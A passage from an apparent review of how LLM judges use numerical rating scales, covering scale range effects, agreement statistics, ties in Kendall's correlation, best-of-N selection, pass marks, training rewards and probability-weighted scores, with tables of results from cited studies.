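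Two thirds of the improvement came from adding a third level, and going beyond seven added nothing. This fits the arithmetic above. One collection, Touché, got worse, falling from 0.427 with two levels to 0.359 with eleven. Its task is to find arguments, and Godfrey and colleagues suspect that their general relevance prompt didn't fit that task, a problem that more levels can't fix.

Sato and colleagues tested ranges of 1–5, 0–9 and 1–100 on their four small tuned models, again averaging ten outputs per text. Their results for English grammar corrections are below. They treat higher kurtosis as a sign of more concentrated scores, and the correlations are with human ratings.

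| Model | Kurtosis, 1–5 | Kurtosis, 0–9 | Kurtosis, 1–100 | Correlation, 1–5 | Correlation, 0–9 | Correlation, 1–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | −0.58 | 1.03 | 5.38 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Mistral | 1.95 | 8.49 | 12.09 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Llama | 0.73 | 3.51 | 2.24 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Qwen | 2.13 | 2.20 | 4.63 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

All four models had their lowest kurtosis on the 1–5 scale, but Qwen was most accurate on 0–9, and Mistral did as well on 1–100 as on 1–5, although its kurtosis was six times as high on 1–100. For translations from English into German, no range beat 0–9 for Llama, although its kurtosis was 21.05 on that scale and 10.19 on 1–5. Gemma did best on 1–100, but with a correlation of only 0.14.

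The range with the least concentrated scores is therefore sometimes less accurate than another range. Sato and colleagues accept this and recommend tuning the range for each model and task on texts with human scores. This is sound advice if there are enough such texts, because most of the differences in the table are so small that a modest sample could reverse them.

### Absolute agreement with people

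The correlations so far ignore leniency and compression, which matter to anyone who uses the score itself. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore used the *intraclass correlation* for absolute agreement. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the texts:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{texts}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{texts}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

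Here $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ is the variance from some raters giving higher scores overall than others, and $\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}$ covers all remaining disagreement. If people give four texts 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a model gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the ordinary correlation is 1, but the estimated intraclass correlation is 0.77. If the model instead halves the spread and gives 1.75, 2.25, 2.75 and 3.25, the estimated intraclass correlation is 0.84. Multiplying everybody's scores by 20 doesn't change the intraclass correlation, so a 0–5 scale can be compared directly with a 0–100 scale.

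Twelve graduate students and six language models each rated 150 items on three scales, 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed. The items included 25 from each of six collections, which cover summaries, chatbot answers, sentence similarity, toxic language, moral choices and truthfulness. In the next table, the first two columns of results compare the students' average with the models' average, and the last two show how reliable each average was.

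| Scale | ICC, people and models | Average gap, as a share of the scale | ICC, people | ICC, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% | 0.953 | 0.947 |

The 0–5 scale came first and the 0–10 scale last, but the margins are narrow. If we treat 0.853 as an ordinary correlation across 150 items, its 95% interval is roughly 0.80 to 0.89, which includes both of the other results. Differences between the scales are somewhat more certain than this interval suggests, because the same raters scored the same items each time. Even so, the 0.013 difference between 0–5 and 0–100 is weak grounds for preferring either.

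The ranking of the scales also changes from task to task. People and models agreed best on 0–5 in four of the six collections, on 0–100 for sentence similarity and on 0–10 for the chatbot answers. For the chatbot answers, agreement was 0.517 on 0–5, 0.570 on 0–10 and 0.470 on 0–100. For the summaries, it was 0.582, 0.463 and 0.567. Each collection contributed only 25 items, so an interval around the 0.517 figure would run from about 0.15 to 0.76. The pooled figures are much higher because the items come from very different tasks and so vary more, which raises the coefficient.

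Li and colleagues overstate their case when they call 0–10 consistently the weakest choice, even if we set aside the chatbot answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with people less on 0–100 (0.624) than on 0–10 (0.670). When they reran Llama and Gemini at four temperatures each, 0–10 came last in five of the eight runs.

The human raters, rather than the models, may be responsible for much of the 0–10 scale's poor showing. The models' average was most reliable on 0–10. But agreement among the six male raters was 0.836 on that scale, compared with 0.904 on 0–5 and 0.898 on 0–100. Their agreement with the models was also lower on 0–10, at 0.751 compared with 0.839 on 0–5. The six female raters agreed with one another almost equally well on 0–5 and 0–10. A new group of raters could easily change the order of the scales.

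### The same answers on thirteen scales

Checking whether a judge gives the same text equivalent scores on different scales doesn't require human ratings. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score its 2,284 answers on thirteen scales, then rescaled the scores and compared those from the other twelve scales with those from the 0–5 scale. The table shows the percentage of answers whose two scores differed by more than ten points. The first column of results pools all six test sets, using Kim and colleagues' reported counts.

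| Scale | All answers | MATH-500 (mathematics) | Arena-Hard (chat requests) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 9.6 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 20.0 |
| 0 to 50 | 10.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 21.4 |
| 0 to 100 | 10.7 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 24.2 |
| 0 to 1,000 | 10.2 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 20.7 |
| −5 to 5 | 11.3 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 21.4 |
| −5 to 2 | 13.8 | 8.6 | 7.2 | 25.7 |
| −3.7 to 8.9 | 14.6 | 8.8 | 7.6 | 25.5 |
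| 0 to 1 | 15.6 | 9.0 | 4.8 | 28.1 |
| 3 to 15 | 15.7 | 8.4 | 9.4 | 27.7 |
| −2.35 to 7.85 | 16.1 | 9.6 | 7.6 | 28.8 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 19.4 | 9.0 | 23.4 | 32.2 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 24.0 | 8.8 | 28.8 | 36.4 |

Across all twelve scales, 14.2% of the scores moved by more than ten points and 5.7% by more than twenty. Rounding alone can't account for this. One step on the 0–5 scale is worth twenty points, so rounding a finer score to the nearest whole number would move it by at most ten.

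The overall figure includes several ranges that hardly anyone would use. For the four ordinary scales at the top of the table, the share is close to 10% whether the scale runs to 10 or to 1,000. Kim and colleagues did not repeat the 0–5 run to measure how many scores move without a change of scale. GPT-5-mini reasons before it answers, and some of its scores probably change from run to run, so the effect of the scale itself may be smaller than 10%.

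Finer scales also lowered some averages. Converted to scores out of 100, Arena-Hard answers averaged 97.4 on 0–5, where most answers in the experiment got full marks, and 93.3 on both 0–10 and 0–100. A likely reason is that the smallest whole-number deduction on 0–5 equals twenty points out of 100. A judge that finds a minor flaw can deduct five points on 0–100, but on 0–5 it has to ignore the flaw, deduct at least a full point or use a decimal.

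Kim and colleagues added two writing and chat collections and divided the eight test sets into two groups. Scores moved by more than ten points in 19.9% of cases in the group where the judge has to weigh quality, and in 11.8% in the group where answers are right or wrong. The groups overlap. Arena-Hard, in the first group, had a rate of 9.9%, lower than three of the four sets with verifiable answers. IFEval had the highest rate, 26.0%, though its instructions are explicit. An answer there can follow some instructions and break others, and having to decide how much partial success is worth may make scores less stable than open-endedness does.

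In a separate test, Kim and colleagues kept the bottom of the range at 0.74 and raised the top, this time comparing the scores with those from the 0–100 scale. An average of 16.0% of scores moved by more than ten points at a width of 0.74, 13.6% at a width of 1.74, and 9.8% at a width of 4. The average then stayed at about 10% up to a width of 15. Very narrow ranges are therefore worth avoiding, but widening the range beyond about four points did not make the scores steadier. Certain ranges with awkward upper limits, such as 7.2, did far more harm than a narrow width.

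These movements largely cancel out in averages. When GPT-5-mini scored eight models' answers to the mathematics problems and chat requests on six of the scales, the models' order never changed. On Arena-Hard, all eight models' scores dropped between the 0–5 and 0–10 scales, by an average of 3.4 points, but the closest pair stayed in order. Each average covers hundreds of answers, and most of the models were several points apart, but two nearly equal models could well change places.

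Averaging repeated scores has a similar effect. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, two GPT-OSS models scored each mathematics solution 64 times with each prompt. The rankings based on the averages correlated at more than 0.9 across prompts, even when one prompt used a 0–7 scale instead of 1–10.

### Are stronger judges steadier?

Kim and colleagues compared seventeen judge models on 568 answers to science and competition mathematics questions, each either right or wrong. The table gives the percentage of scores that changed between the 0–5 scale and the 0.74–1.48 scale. The last column gives AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a right answer above a wrong one, with ties counting as half.

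| Judge model | Moved by more than 10 points | Moved by more than 20 points | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7 | 4.9 | 0.934 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16.7 | 2.5 | 0.930 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13.7 | 12.1 | 0.919 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.1 | 10.2 | 0.916 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0.907 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.0 | 7.6 | 0.898 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.0 | 84.0 | 0.888 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 51.6 | 45.1 | 0.879 |
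| Gemma-3-4B | 88.0 | 86.1 | 0.875 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 17.8 | 0.841 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.7 | 14.1 | 0.841 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.1 | 92.6 | 0.696 |

Newer and more accurate judges were generally steadier, and within the GPT-OSS and Gemma families, larger models were steadier than smaller ones. There are clear exceptions, though. Qwen3-8B changed fewer scores than Qwen3-32B, and far fewer than GPT-OSS-20B, which is much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

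Part of the steadiness may come from all-or-nothing scoring. A judge that gives right answers the maximum and wrong ones the minimum will have the same rescaled scores on any range. Qwen3.7-Plus looks like such a judge, since it scored right answers 80.8 points higher than wrong ones on average, and every score that moved by more than ten points also moved by more than twenty. For Llama-3.1-70B the gap was only 23.9 points, so it must have used the middle of the scale much more, where a change of range can shift scores more. A judge that is steady on right-or-wrong questions might be less so on essays, where few texts deserve either extreme. The test also covers only one unusual change of scale.

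For ordinary scales and open-ended answers, the best evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who calculated the absolute agreement between each model's own scores on 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 scales. On the chatbot answers, agreement was 0.868 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.822 for GPT-4o, 0.680 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.479 for Mistral-7B. On the moral choices, all four models were close to 0.95, so Mistral's low agreement was specific to certain tasks. All the models ran at temperature 1, so some of this disagreement would have appeared between two runs on the same scale.

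An earlier study, *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (Lee, Hong and Thorne, 2024), found no simple link between a model's capability and the consistency of its scores. It tested GPT-3.5 and four open models with 7 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 did best of the five on a standard chatbot test, but Mistral's scores on 1–5 and 1–10 agreed with each other better than GPT-3.5's did on most criteria. Replacing the numbers with words reduced agreement more than changing the range did. Scores on 1–5 matched those on 1–10 better than they matched a five-step scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and yes-or-no verdicts matched the 1–10 scores poorly.

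### Why the studies disagree

Stureborg and colleagues found a ten-point scale better than a five-point one, while Li and colleagues found 0–10 the worst of the scales they tested. These results are compatible because the two studies measured agreement differently. Stureborg and colleagues used Kendall's correlation, which depends only on the order of the texts and on how ties are treated (short scales produce more ties). Li and colleagues used the intraclass correlation, which also falls when a judge is too generous or uses too little of the scale. Moving from five to ten points could therefore improve a judge's ordering while making its scores more lenient than people's.

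The short scales in the two studies also differ in how many levels they offer. GPT-4 had five whole numbers to choose from. Raters in the later study could give fractional scores such as 3.5 or 4.25 on the 0–5 scale, and Li and colleagues then averaged six models' scores, which created still more intermediate values. They allowed fractions to isolate the effect of the numerical range. Their study is therefore evidence about which range people and models use most similarly, but it can't show whether five whole numbers are enough.

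Averaging over models also hides differences between them. Mistral agreed with people best on the 0–100 scale (0.643, against 0.596 on 0–5), while Llama's agreement was 0.744 on both scales. A single judge may therefore not behave like the panel.

Newer models may handle long scales better, which could explain why a 100-point scale hurt in one study and helped in another. The GPT-4 of 2023 did worse on 1–100 than on 1–10, while all three of the 2026 judges that Gondara and colleagues tested did better on 0–100 than on 1–5. But the later study had no 10-point scale, used different texts and took GPT-4's ratings as its reference. GPT-4 had also done better on the 100-point scale than on the 5-point scale. Running old and new judges on the same human-rated texts with 5, 10 and 100 points would settle whether the age of the models explains the difference.

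### Choosing a scale

No scale is best in every case, and the differences in accuracy between five points and a hundred are mostly small. For a single whole-number score, five points is a little coarse, and around ten is enough to capture nearly all of a judge's impressions. A 100-point scale does no harm with recent judges and may help slightly, as long as nobody treats it as having a hundred levels, since the gap between an 83 and an 85 means very little. There is no good reason to go to 1,000 points. The one study here that includes a 1,000-point scale did not measure whether it improved accuracy, and found that its scores matched those on a 0–5 scale no more closely than ten-point scores did.

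If the final score is an average over several runs or several judges, a short scale works as well as a wide one, and its few levels are easier to define in the prompt. A scale that starts at 0 or 1 and ends at a familiar whole number at least four or five points higher avoids the worst instability.

Using one scale consistently matters more than which scale is used. About one in ten of GPT-5-mini's scores moved by more than ten points when it switched between ordinary scales, so an individual text's 4 out of 5 cannot simply be converted to 80 out of 100. A pass mark set on one scale needs checking against human decisions before it is used on another.

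## What ties and compressed scores do to rankings and thresholds

Studies usually use a single number to summarize how well a judge model ranks texts. When many texts have the same score, that number depends heavily on how the study counts ties.

Suppose people have ordered ten texts from worst to best. A judge model scores the worst two at 80, the next five at 90 and the best three at 95. Of the 45 possible pairs, it orders 31 correctly and ties the other 14 (one pair at 80, ten at 90 and three at 95).

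Let $C$ be the number of pairs that the judge and the humans put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders. $T_h$ counts the pairs that only the humans tie, $T_m$ those that only the judge ties, and $T_{hm}$ those that both tie. Two common versions of Kendall's correlation are

$$\tau_a = \frac{C - D}{C + D + T_h + T_m + T_{hm}}, \qquad \tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m)}}.$$

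Here $\tau_a$ is 31/45, or 0.69, and $\tau_b$ is $31/\sqrt{31 \times 45}$, or 0.83. Accuracy on the untied pairs is 1.0. A judge that gave 90 to nine of the texts and 95 to the best one would also get 1.0 on this last measure.

### Giving credit for correct ties

People also consider some texts equally good, and neither version of Kendall's correlation rewards a judge for recognising this. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, proposed a measure for machine translation that does:

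$$\text{acc}_{eq} = \frac{C + T_{hm}}{C + D + T_h + T_m + T_{hm}}$$

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge and the humans agree, including ties. Scoring programs that output many decimals almost never produce an exact tie, so they would miss nearly every tie in the human ratings. Deutsch and colleagues therefore add *tie calibration*, which treats two scores as tied if they differ by no more than a threshold $\varepsilon$. They choose the threshold separately for each scorer to maximize its accuracy.

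The table applies these measures to the judge above, first against the full human ranking and then against a human ranking that ties the middle five texts. The last column adds a judge with finer scores, which gives the ten texts 70, 75, 84, 84.5, 85, 85.5, 86, 92, 95 and 98.

| Measure | Coarse judge, humans rank all ten | Coarse judge, humans tie the middle five | Finer judge, humans tie the middle five |
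|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau_a$ | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| $\tau_b$ | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy with credit for ties | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| The same, after tie calibration | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The coarse judge does better on two of the four measures and the finer judge on the other two. Tie calibration helps only the finer judge. With a threshold of 2 points, it merges exactly the five scores that should be equal, but it can't separate two texts that both have a 90.

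When GPT-4 scored translations with the GEMBA prompts, it tied between 47% and 70% of pairs. Deutsch and colleagues found that it ranked 1st, 6th or 15th among the scorers, depending on the statistic used to compare them. They also found a loophole in the usual practice of calculating a correlation for each source sentence and averaging the results. If a scorer gives every translation of a sentence the same score, the correlation is undefined and the sentence drops out of the average. A scorer could therefore improve its result by tying all the translations of a sentence when they are hard to rank.

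The new measure has become standard at WMT, the main annual conference on machine translation, which also runs competitions. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) uses it with tie calibration as the official measure for individual segments, as the organisers had the year before. Outside the competition, *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from Cohere, uses Deutsch and colleagues' pairwise accuracy to compare evaluation methods on 24,000 translated segments. But IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a similar competition for spoken language, uses $\tau_b$ instead.

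Crediting ties also has drawbacks. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) lists results for 26 scorers on English-to-German translations from 2024. Two of them are deliberately uninformed and give all translations of a source text the same score. They still reach an accuracy of 0.429, which must be the share of pairs that the human annotators tied. The best scorer reaches only 0.542, so an accuracy near 0.5 is relatively good.

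Dilanni and Deutsch also object that the measure doesn't account for how large a difference is. In another test, the measure ranked two further rounds of human ratings 5th and 8th, behind several automatic scorers. They propose correlating a judge's score differences between every two translations of the same source with the human score differences. This ranked the two human rounds 1st and 2nd. With this method, a judge that ties two translations loses little if people see little difference between them.

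Judges can also declare too few ties. *FiRE* (2026) uses language models to compare two translations directly. When human annotators considered two English-to-Chinese translations equally fluent, GPT-4o judged them equal only 2.2% of the time.

### How often judges tie a good and a bad answer

Ties matter more when one answer really is better. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* had twelve open-weight judge models score two answers to each of 5,000 prompts, one preferred by GPT-4 and one rejected. Strict agreement is the share of prompts for which the judge scored the preferred answer higher, while lenient agreement also counts ties as correct. The table gives both for six of the judges, along with their average, which is the expected accuracy if ties are broken at random.

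| Judge model | Strict, 1–5 | Lenient, 1–5 | Random tie-breaks, 1–5 | Strict, 1–10 | Lenient, 1–10 | Random tie-breaks, 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 50.1 | 92.6 | 71.4 | 61.2 | 88.3 | 74.8 |
| Selene 70B | 50.0 | 93.8 | 71.9 | 56.4 | 90.4 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 37.1 | 88.5 | 62.8 | 49.8 | 77.7 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 35.7 | 87.5 | 61.6 | 38.9 | 83.1 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.5 | 75.3 | 53.9 | 42.6 | 65.5 | 54.1 |
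| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9 | 85.9 | 51.4 | 34.3 | 68.1 | 51.2 |

On the five-point scale, Llama 3 70B gave tied scores to 42.5% of the pairs and got 7.4% wrong. InternLM2.5 tied 69.0%, so its agreement with GPT-4 is 17% if ties count as disagreement and 86% if they count as agreement.

For all twelve judges, moving to a ten-point scale raised strict agreement and lowered lenient agreement. Most gained little accuracy, because they were right on only about half of the newly separated pairs. InternLM2.5 separated another 35.2% of the pairs, 17.4% correctly and 17.8% incorrectly. With the remaining ties broken at random, accuracy fell slightly for InternLM2.5 and four other judges. Llama 3 70B gained the most, at 3.4 percentage points. The scores were sampled at temperature 0.7, so chance variation probably broke some of the ties.

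The same paper warns that breaking ties at random makes a judge look better than it is. A judge that orders 40% of pairs correctly and 10% incorrectly, and ties the other 50%, gets 65% accuracy this way. That figure is still the right one for a user who has to pick an answer each time, as long as they compare it with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Choosing the best of several answers

Many applications generate several answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score, a method called *best-of-N*. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested it on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 scored four answers to each prompt from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared its choices with reference scores that came with the data, and measured how much of the possible improvement they achieved:

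$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's choice} - \text{quality of a random choice}}{\text{quality of the best answer} - \text{quality of a random choice}}$$

GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference at 0.47 over the whole collection, but recovery was only 21.0%. The judge chose the best answer for 31.6% of the prompts, while random choice would pick it for 25%.

The correlation was misleading because most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, and a judge's scores can reflect this even if the judge can't tell which answers to a given prompt are better. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27.

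GPT-5 also tied 66.5% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt, and in 99% of prompts at least two answers shared the top score. Landesberg attributes this to the judge using only about 20 different values, but 20 evenly used values would produce far fewer ties. Two answers would tie 5% of the time, and the top score among four would be shared about 10% of the time. The actual tie rate is equivalent to about 1.5 equally used values per prompt. The scores for any one prompt must therefore cluster on one or two values, either because the answers are similar or because the judge gives some values more often than others.

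Ties at the top score do more harm when a judge chooses among more answers. Suppose a judge gives its top score of 95 to the best 30% of answers and ranks the rest perfectly. With four answers, two or more get a 95 about 35% of the time, and with sixteen this happens 97% of the time. A random pick from the tied answers beats 85% of all answers on average. The true best of sixteen would beat 94% on average, and the best of a hundred 99%, but this judge's pick can't average more than 85%, however many answers it scores.

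With so many ties, the tie-breaking rule decides much of the outcome. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a judge scores each answer from 0 to 100, and if several share the top score, the first one generated is chosen. This is harmless if the answers are independent samples, but if each is an attempt to improve the last, the rule favours the earliest and probably weakest of the tied answers.

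Converting the scores to match human ones doesn't help, because tied scores stay tied. When Landesberg recalibrated five judges' scores without changing their order, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery hardly changed.

When GPT-5 saw both answers at once, ties on 7,000 pairs fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%, although 500 very easy pairs inflate both recovery figures. Where the separate scores had tied but the reference favored one answer, GPT-5 picked that answer in 78.5% of direct comparisons. It could therefore often tell apart answers that it had scored the same.

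Direct comparison takes many judgments, because four answers make six pairs and sixteen make 120. In a stricter test, the judges compared every pair among four answers, and Landesberg accounted for the number of comparisons. Direct comparison did worse than separate scores in that test.

Comparisons also produce ties. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had language models choose the best of eight translations by comparing every pair in both orders. On English-to-Chinese texts, Gemini 3.5 Flash with reasoning tied 12.8% of pairs and Gemini 2.5 Flash tied 62.1%. The newer model scored far higher on $\tau_a$, at 0.231 compared with 0.103, but the older one picked the best translation slightly more often, for 21.2% of the texts compared with 17.7%. That difference is about seven texts out of 198 and may be chance, but it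 shows that $\tau_a$ may be a poor guide to the choice a user cares about.

### Pass marks

When a judge's scores cluster on a few values, a small change in the pass mark affects far more texts at some points on the scale than at others. In the example with ten texts, any mark from 81 to 90 passes eight texts and any mark from 91 to 95 passes three. No pass mark can select the best five, because that would mean passing only two of the five texts tied at 90.

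If the pass mark is a score the model gives often, the pass rate depends heavily on whether a text must reach the mark or exceed it. Under one of the GEMBA prompts, GPT-4 gave 53.3% of translations exactly 95. A rule of "at least 95" would pass about 62% of all the translations, while "more than 95" would pass about 9%.

In a new WMT (2026) task, entrants identify translations without errors, which could be published without human review. Entrants who submit ordinary quality scores must state the threshold above which a translation counts as error-free, and WMT also asks whether a score equal to it passes.

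A pass mark well away from the favoured scores is more robust. Claude Haiku gave a score of 3.5 or 7.5 to nearly all the Thai bar exam essays it graded, so almost the same essays would pass at any pass mark from 4 to 7.5. But this also means the examining body can't make the exam slightly harder or easier by moving the pass mark.

Even without ties, compressed scores can make the pass rate very sensitive to the pass mark. In the peer review study, human ratings had a mean of 5.13 and a standard deviation of 1.21, while the ratings based on GPT-4o-mini's advice had a mean of 6.40 and a standard deviation of 0.32. If both followed a bell curve, raising the pass mark from 6 to 7 would reduce the share of papers that pass from 24% to 6% with the human ratings, but from 89% to 3% with the model's. Someone who copies a pass mark from a human scale can therefore pass almost everything or almost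 nothing. Passing a fixed share of the texts avoids this, provided there are few ties near the cutoff.

Compressed scores can also hide serious disagreement about a text. Akarajaradwong and colleagues report that three examiners gave one bar exam answer 1, 7 and 8, while three judge models gave it between 5.5 and 6. With a pass mark of 5, all three models would pass the answer, and their scores would give no sign that one examiner had scored it far below that mark.

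Scores near a pass mark may also change from run to run. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that judge models' scores for the same text agree poorly across runs. The summary in the earlier sampling example, which scored 85, 90 or 95 depending on the run, would reach a pass mark of 90 in 65% of runs. On a coarse scale, scores change in large steps, so a text can move from a clear fail to a clear pass with no score in between.

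### Comparing systems by their average scores

People who compare two translation systems or chatbots usually average each one's scores over hundreds of texts. Exact ties between these averages are so rare that *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) ignores them when comparing whole systems.

Averaging can reveal small differences between systems even when a judge gives only two scores. Suppose system A gets a 95 on 50% of its texts and system B gets a 95 on 53%, with a 90 on the rest. Their averages are 92.50 and 92.65. The scores have a standard deviation of about 2.5, so with $N$ independent texts per system, the standard error of the difference is about $2.5\sqrt{2/N}$. The difference is twice its standard error at about 2,200 texts per system. Fewer texts are enough if both systems respond to the same prompts, because differences in prompt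 difficulty then cancel out.

Coarse scores increase the number of texts needed to tell two systems apart. If a judge's unrounded scores follow a bell curve and are all slightly higher for system B, detecting the difference takes about 1.6 times as many texts when the judge only sorts them into a better and a worse half as when it reports the unrounded scores. If 95% of the texts get the top score instead, it takes about 4.5 times as many as with unrounded scores. Strong systems are therefore hard to compare on easy texts. Harder texts move more scores away from the top, and the WMT organisers selected difficult source texts for their 2025 competition.

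In that competition, judge models did much better with averages. Lavie and colleagues compared 45 scorers on 14 language pairs. GPT-4.1 ranked first at comparing whole translation systems but 18th at comparing individual translations of the same source text. Claude 4 ranked 2nd and 31st. Simple formulas that measure overlap with a human translation did better than either model on individual translations. Ties could explain part of this gap, since they lower a judge's accuracy on single pairs of translations and largely disappear from averages, but Lavie and colleagues do not determine the cause.

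Rating more texts won't help separate two systems if the differences between their texts never change the score. If a judge gives 95 to everything both systems write, their averages will be equal however many texts it rates. A larger sample also doesn't remove a judge's bias toward one system's style, because the average converges to the wrong value.

Averaging compressed scores can even reverse the ranking of two systems when they differ in consistency. Suppose a judge rounds each text's true score to the nearest of its most common scores, 80, 90 and 95. System A's texts all deserve a 92, and each gets a 90. Half of system B's texts deserve a 93 and get a 95, and the other half deserve an 86 and get a 90. System B has the lower true average, 89.5 against 92, but the judge gives it the higher average score, 92.5 against 90. A larger sample would not correct this ranking and would make it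 look more certain.

When two systems have different mixes of scores, the comparison of their averages depends more on how the judge spaces those scores. The share of texts at each score therefore gives some warning of the problem. If replacing 80, 90 and 95 with 1, 2 and 3 changes which system has the higher average, the comparison is too fragile to rely on.

### Scores as training rewards

Developers also use judge models' scores as rewards when they train other models. One widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

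$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{SD}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. If all the answers to a prompt get the same score, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. If a judge gives 90% of answers the same score, and its scores are independent, all eight answers will get that score in about 43% of groups of eight.

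Leniency and uniform compression do no harm here, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation remove both. But the division also gives small differences the same weight as large ones. The last answer gets an $A_i$ of 1.73 whether the rewards are 90, 90, 90 and 95 or 10, 10, 10 and 95. If the judge's ratings vary between two scores it uses often, a chance 95 among several 90s will affect the model's training as much as a real improvement would.

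Landesberg expects weak signals within a prompt to make training noisier or slower, but did not train any models, so the size of the effect is unknown. Some designs should reduce this effect. For training, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* has a judge score each rubric item from 0 to 10, then combines the scores with weights. The total can take far more values than a single score, so ties should be rarer, although the judge's favourite numbers can still distort each item's score.

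## Reading a finer score from the model's probabilities

When a judge model gives two texts a 4, the *probability-weighted score* can often still separate them. It multiplies each score $s$ on the scale by the probability $p(s)$ that the model gives it and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_s s \cdot p(s)$$

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.05, 0.80 and 0.15 to the scores 3, 4 and 5 for one summary, and 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05 for another. Greedy decoding outputs a 4 for both. Weighting each score by its probability gives 4.10 for the first summary and 3.85 for the second, because the more likely alternative to a 4 was a 5 for the first and a 3 for the second.

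Liu and colleagues introduced this method in G-EVAL to solve two problems. On some tasks one digit, such as 3 on a 1 to 5 scale, dominated the scores, which left little variation to correlate with human ratings. The models also kept giving whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many texts tied.

The table shows how well the scores agreed with the SummEval experts' scores. Token probabilities were available for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4 at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated GPT-4's by sampling 20 scores per summary. The figures are averages over the four qualities, recalculated because some of the published averages don't match the published results for each quality.

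| Judge model | Score used | Spearman's correlation | Kendall's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Printed | 0.347 | 0.317 |
| GPT-3.5 | Weighted by token probabilities | 0.409 | 0.323 |
| GPT-4 | Printed | 0.519 | 0.462 |
| GPT-4 | Weighted by 20 samples | 0.536 | 0.443 |

Weighting helped GPT-3.5 more than GPT-4, and it lowered GPT-4's Kendall correlation. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the way that statistic treats ties, and a simple example shows that this could explain it. Suppose a judge orders 55 of 100 pairs correctly and 9 incorrectly, and ties the other 36. Its $\tau_b$ is 0.575. If weighting breaks all 36 ties, 22 of them correctly, $\tau_b$ falls to 0.54, even though the new orderings are better than chance. Meanwhile, $\tau_a$ rises from 0.46 to 0.54.

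The weighted average also did better in most later comparisons. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), it was more accurate than the most probable score in 92 of 120 cases.

### When the probabilities are hidden

When a provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, the usual substitute is still to sample many scores and average them. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025), for example, reports running a G-EVAL prompt 20 times at temperature 1. Stureborg and colleagues used the same method with ten samples.

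A single sampled score can be very noisy. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, judges scored each answer ten times at temperature 0.7. Even for the steadiest judges, only 70% to 80% of the scores matched the most frequent score for that answer, and for the least steady, only 40% to 50% did.

In the example with weighted scores of 4.10 and 3.85, the better summary scores higher only 30% of the time when each summary is sampled once. The two tie 62% of the time, and the worse one scores higher 8% of the time. With five samples each, the averages still tie in about 20% of cases and come out in the wrong order in 10%. With twenty, both figures are about 3%. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

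The samples also need to come from temperature 1 to estimate the model's own probabilities. At temperature 0.5, the same two summaries would average 4.03 and 3.94 no matter how many samples one drew, a gap about a third as large as the original.

Thelwall and Yang (2025) point out in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* that users pay for every request, and that earlier studies of research quality had queried ChatGPT 5 to 30 times per article.

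### Weighted scores, the probability of "yes" and probes

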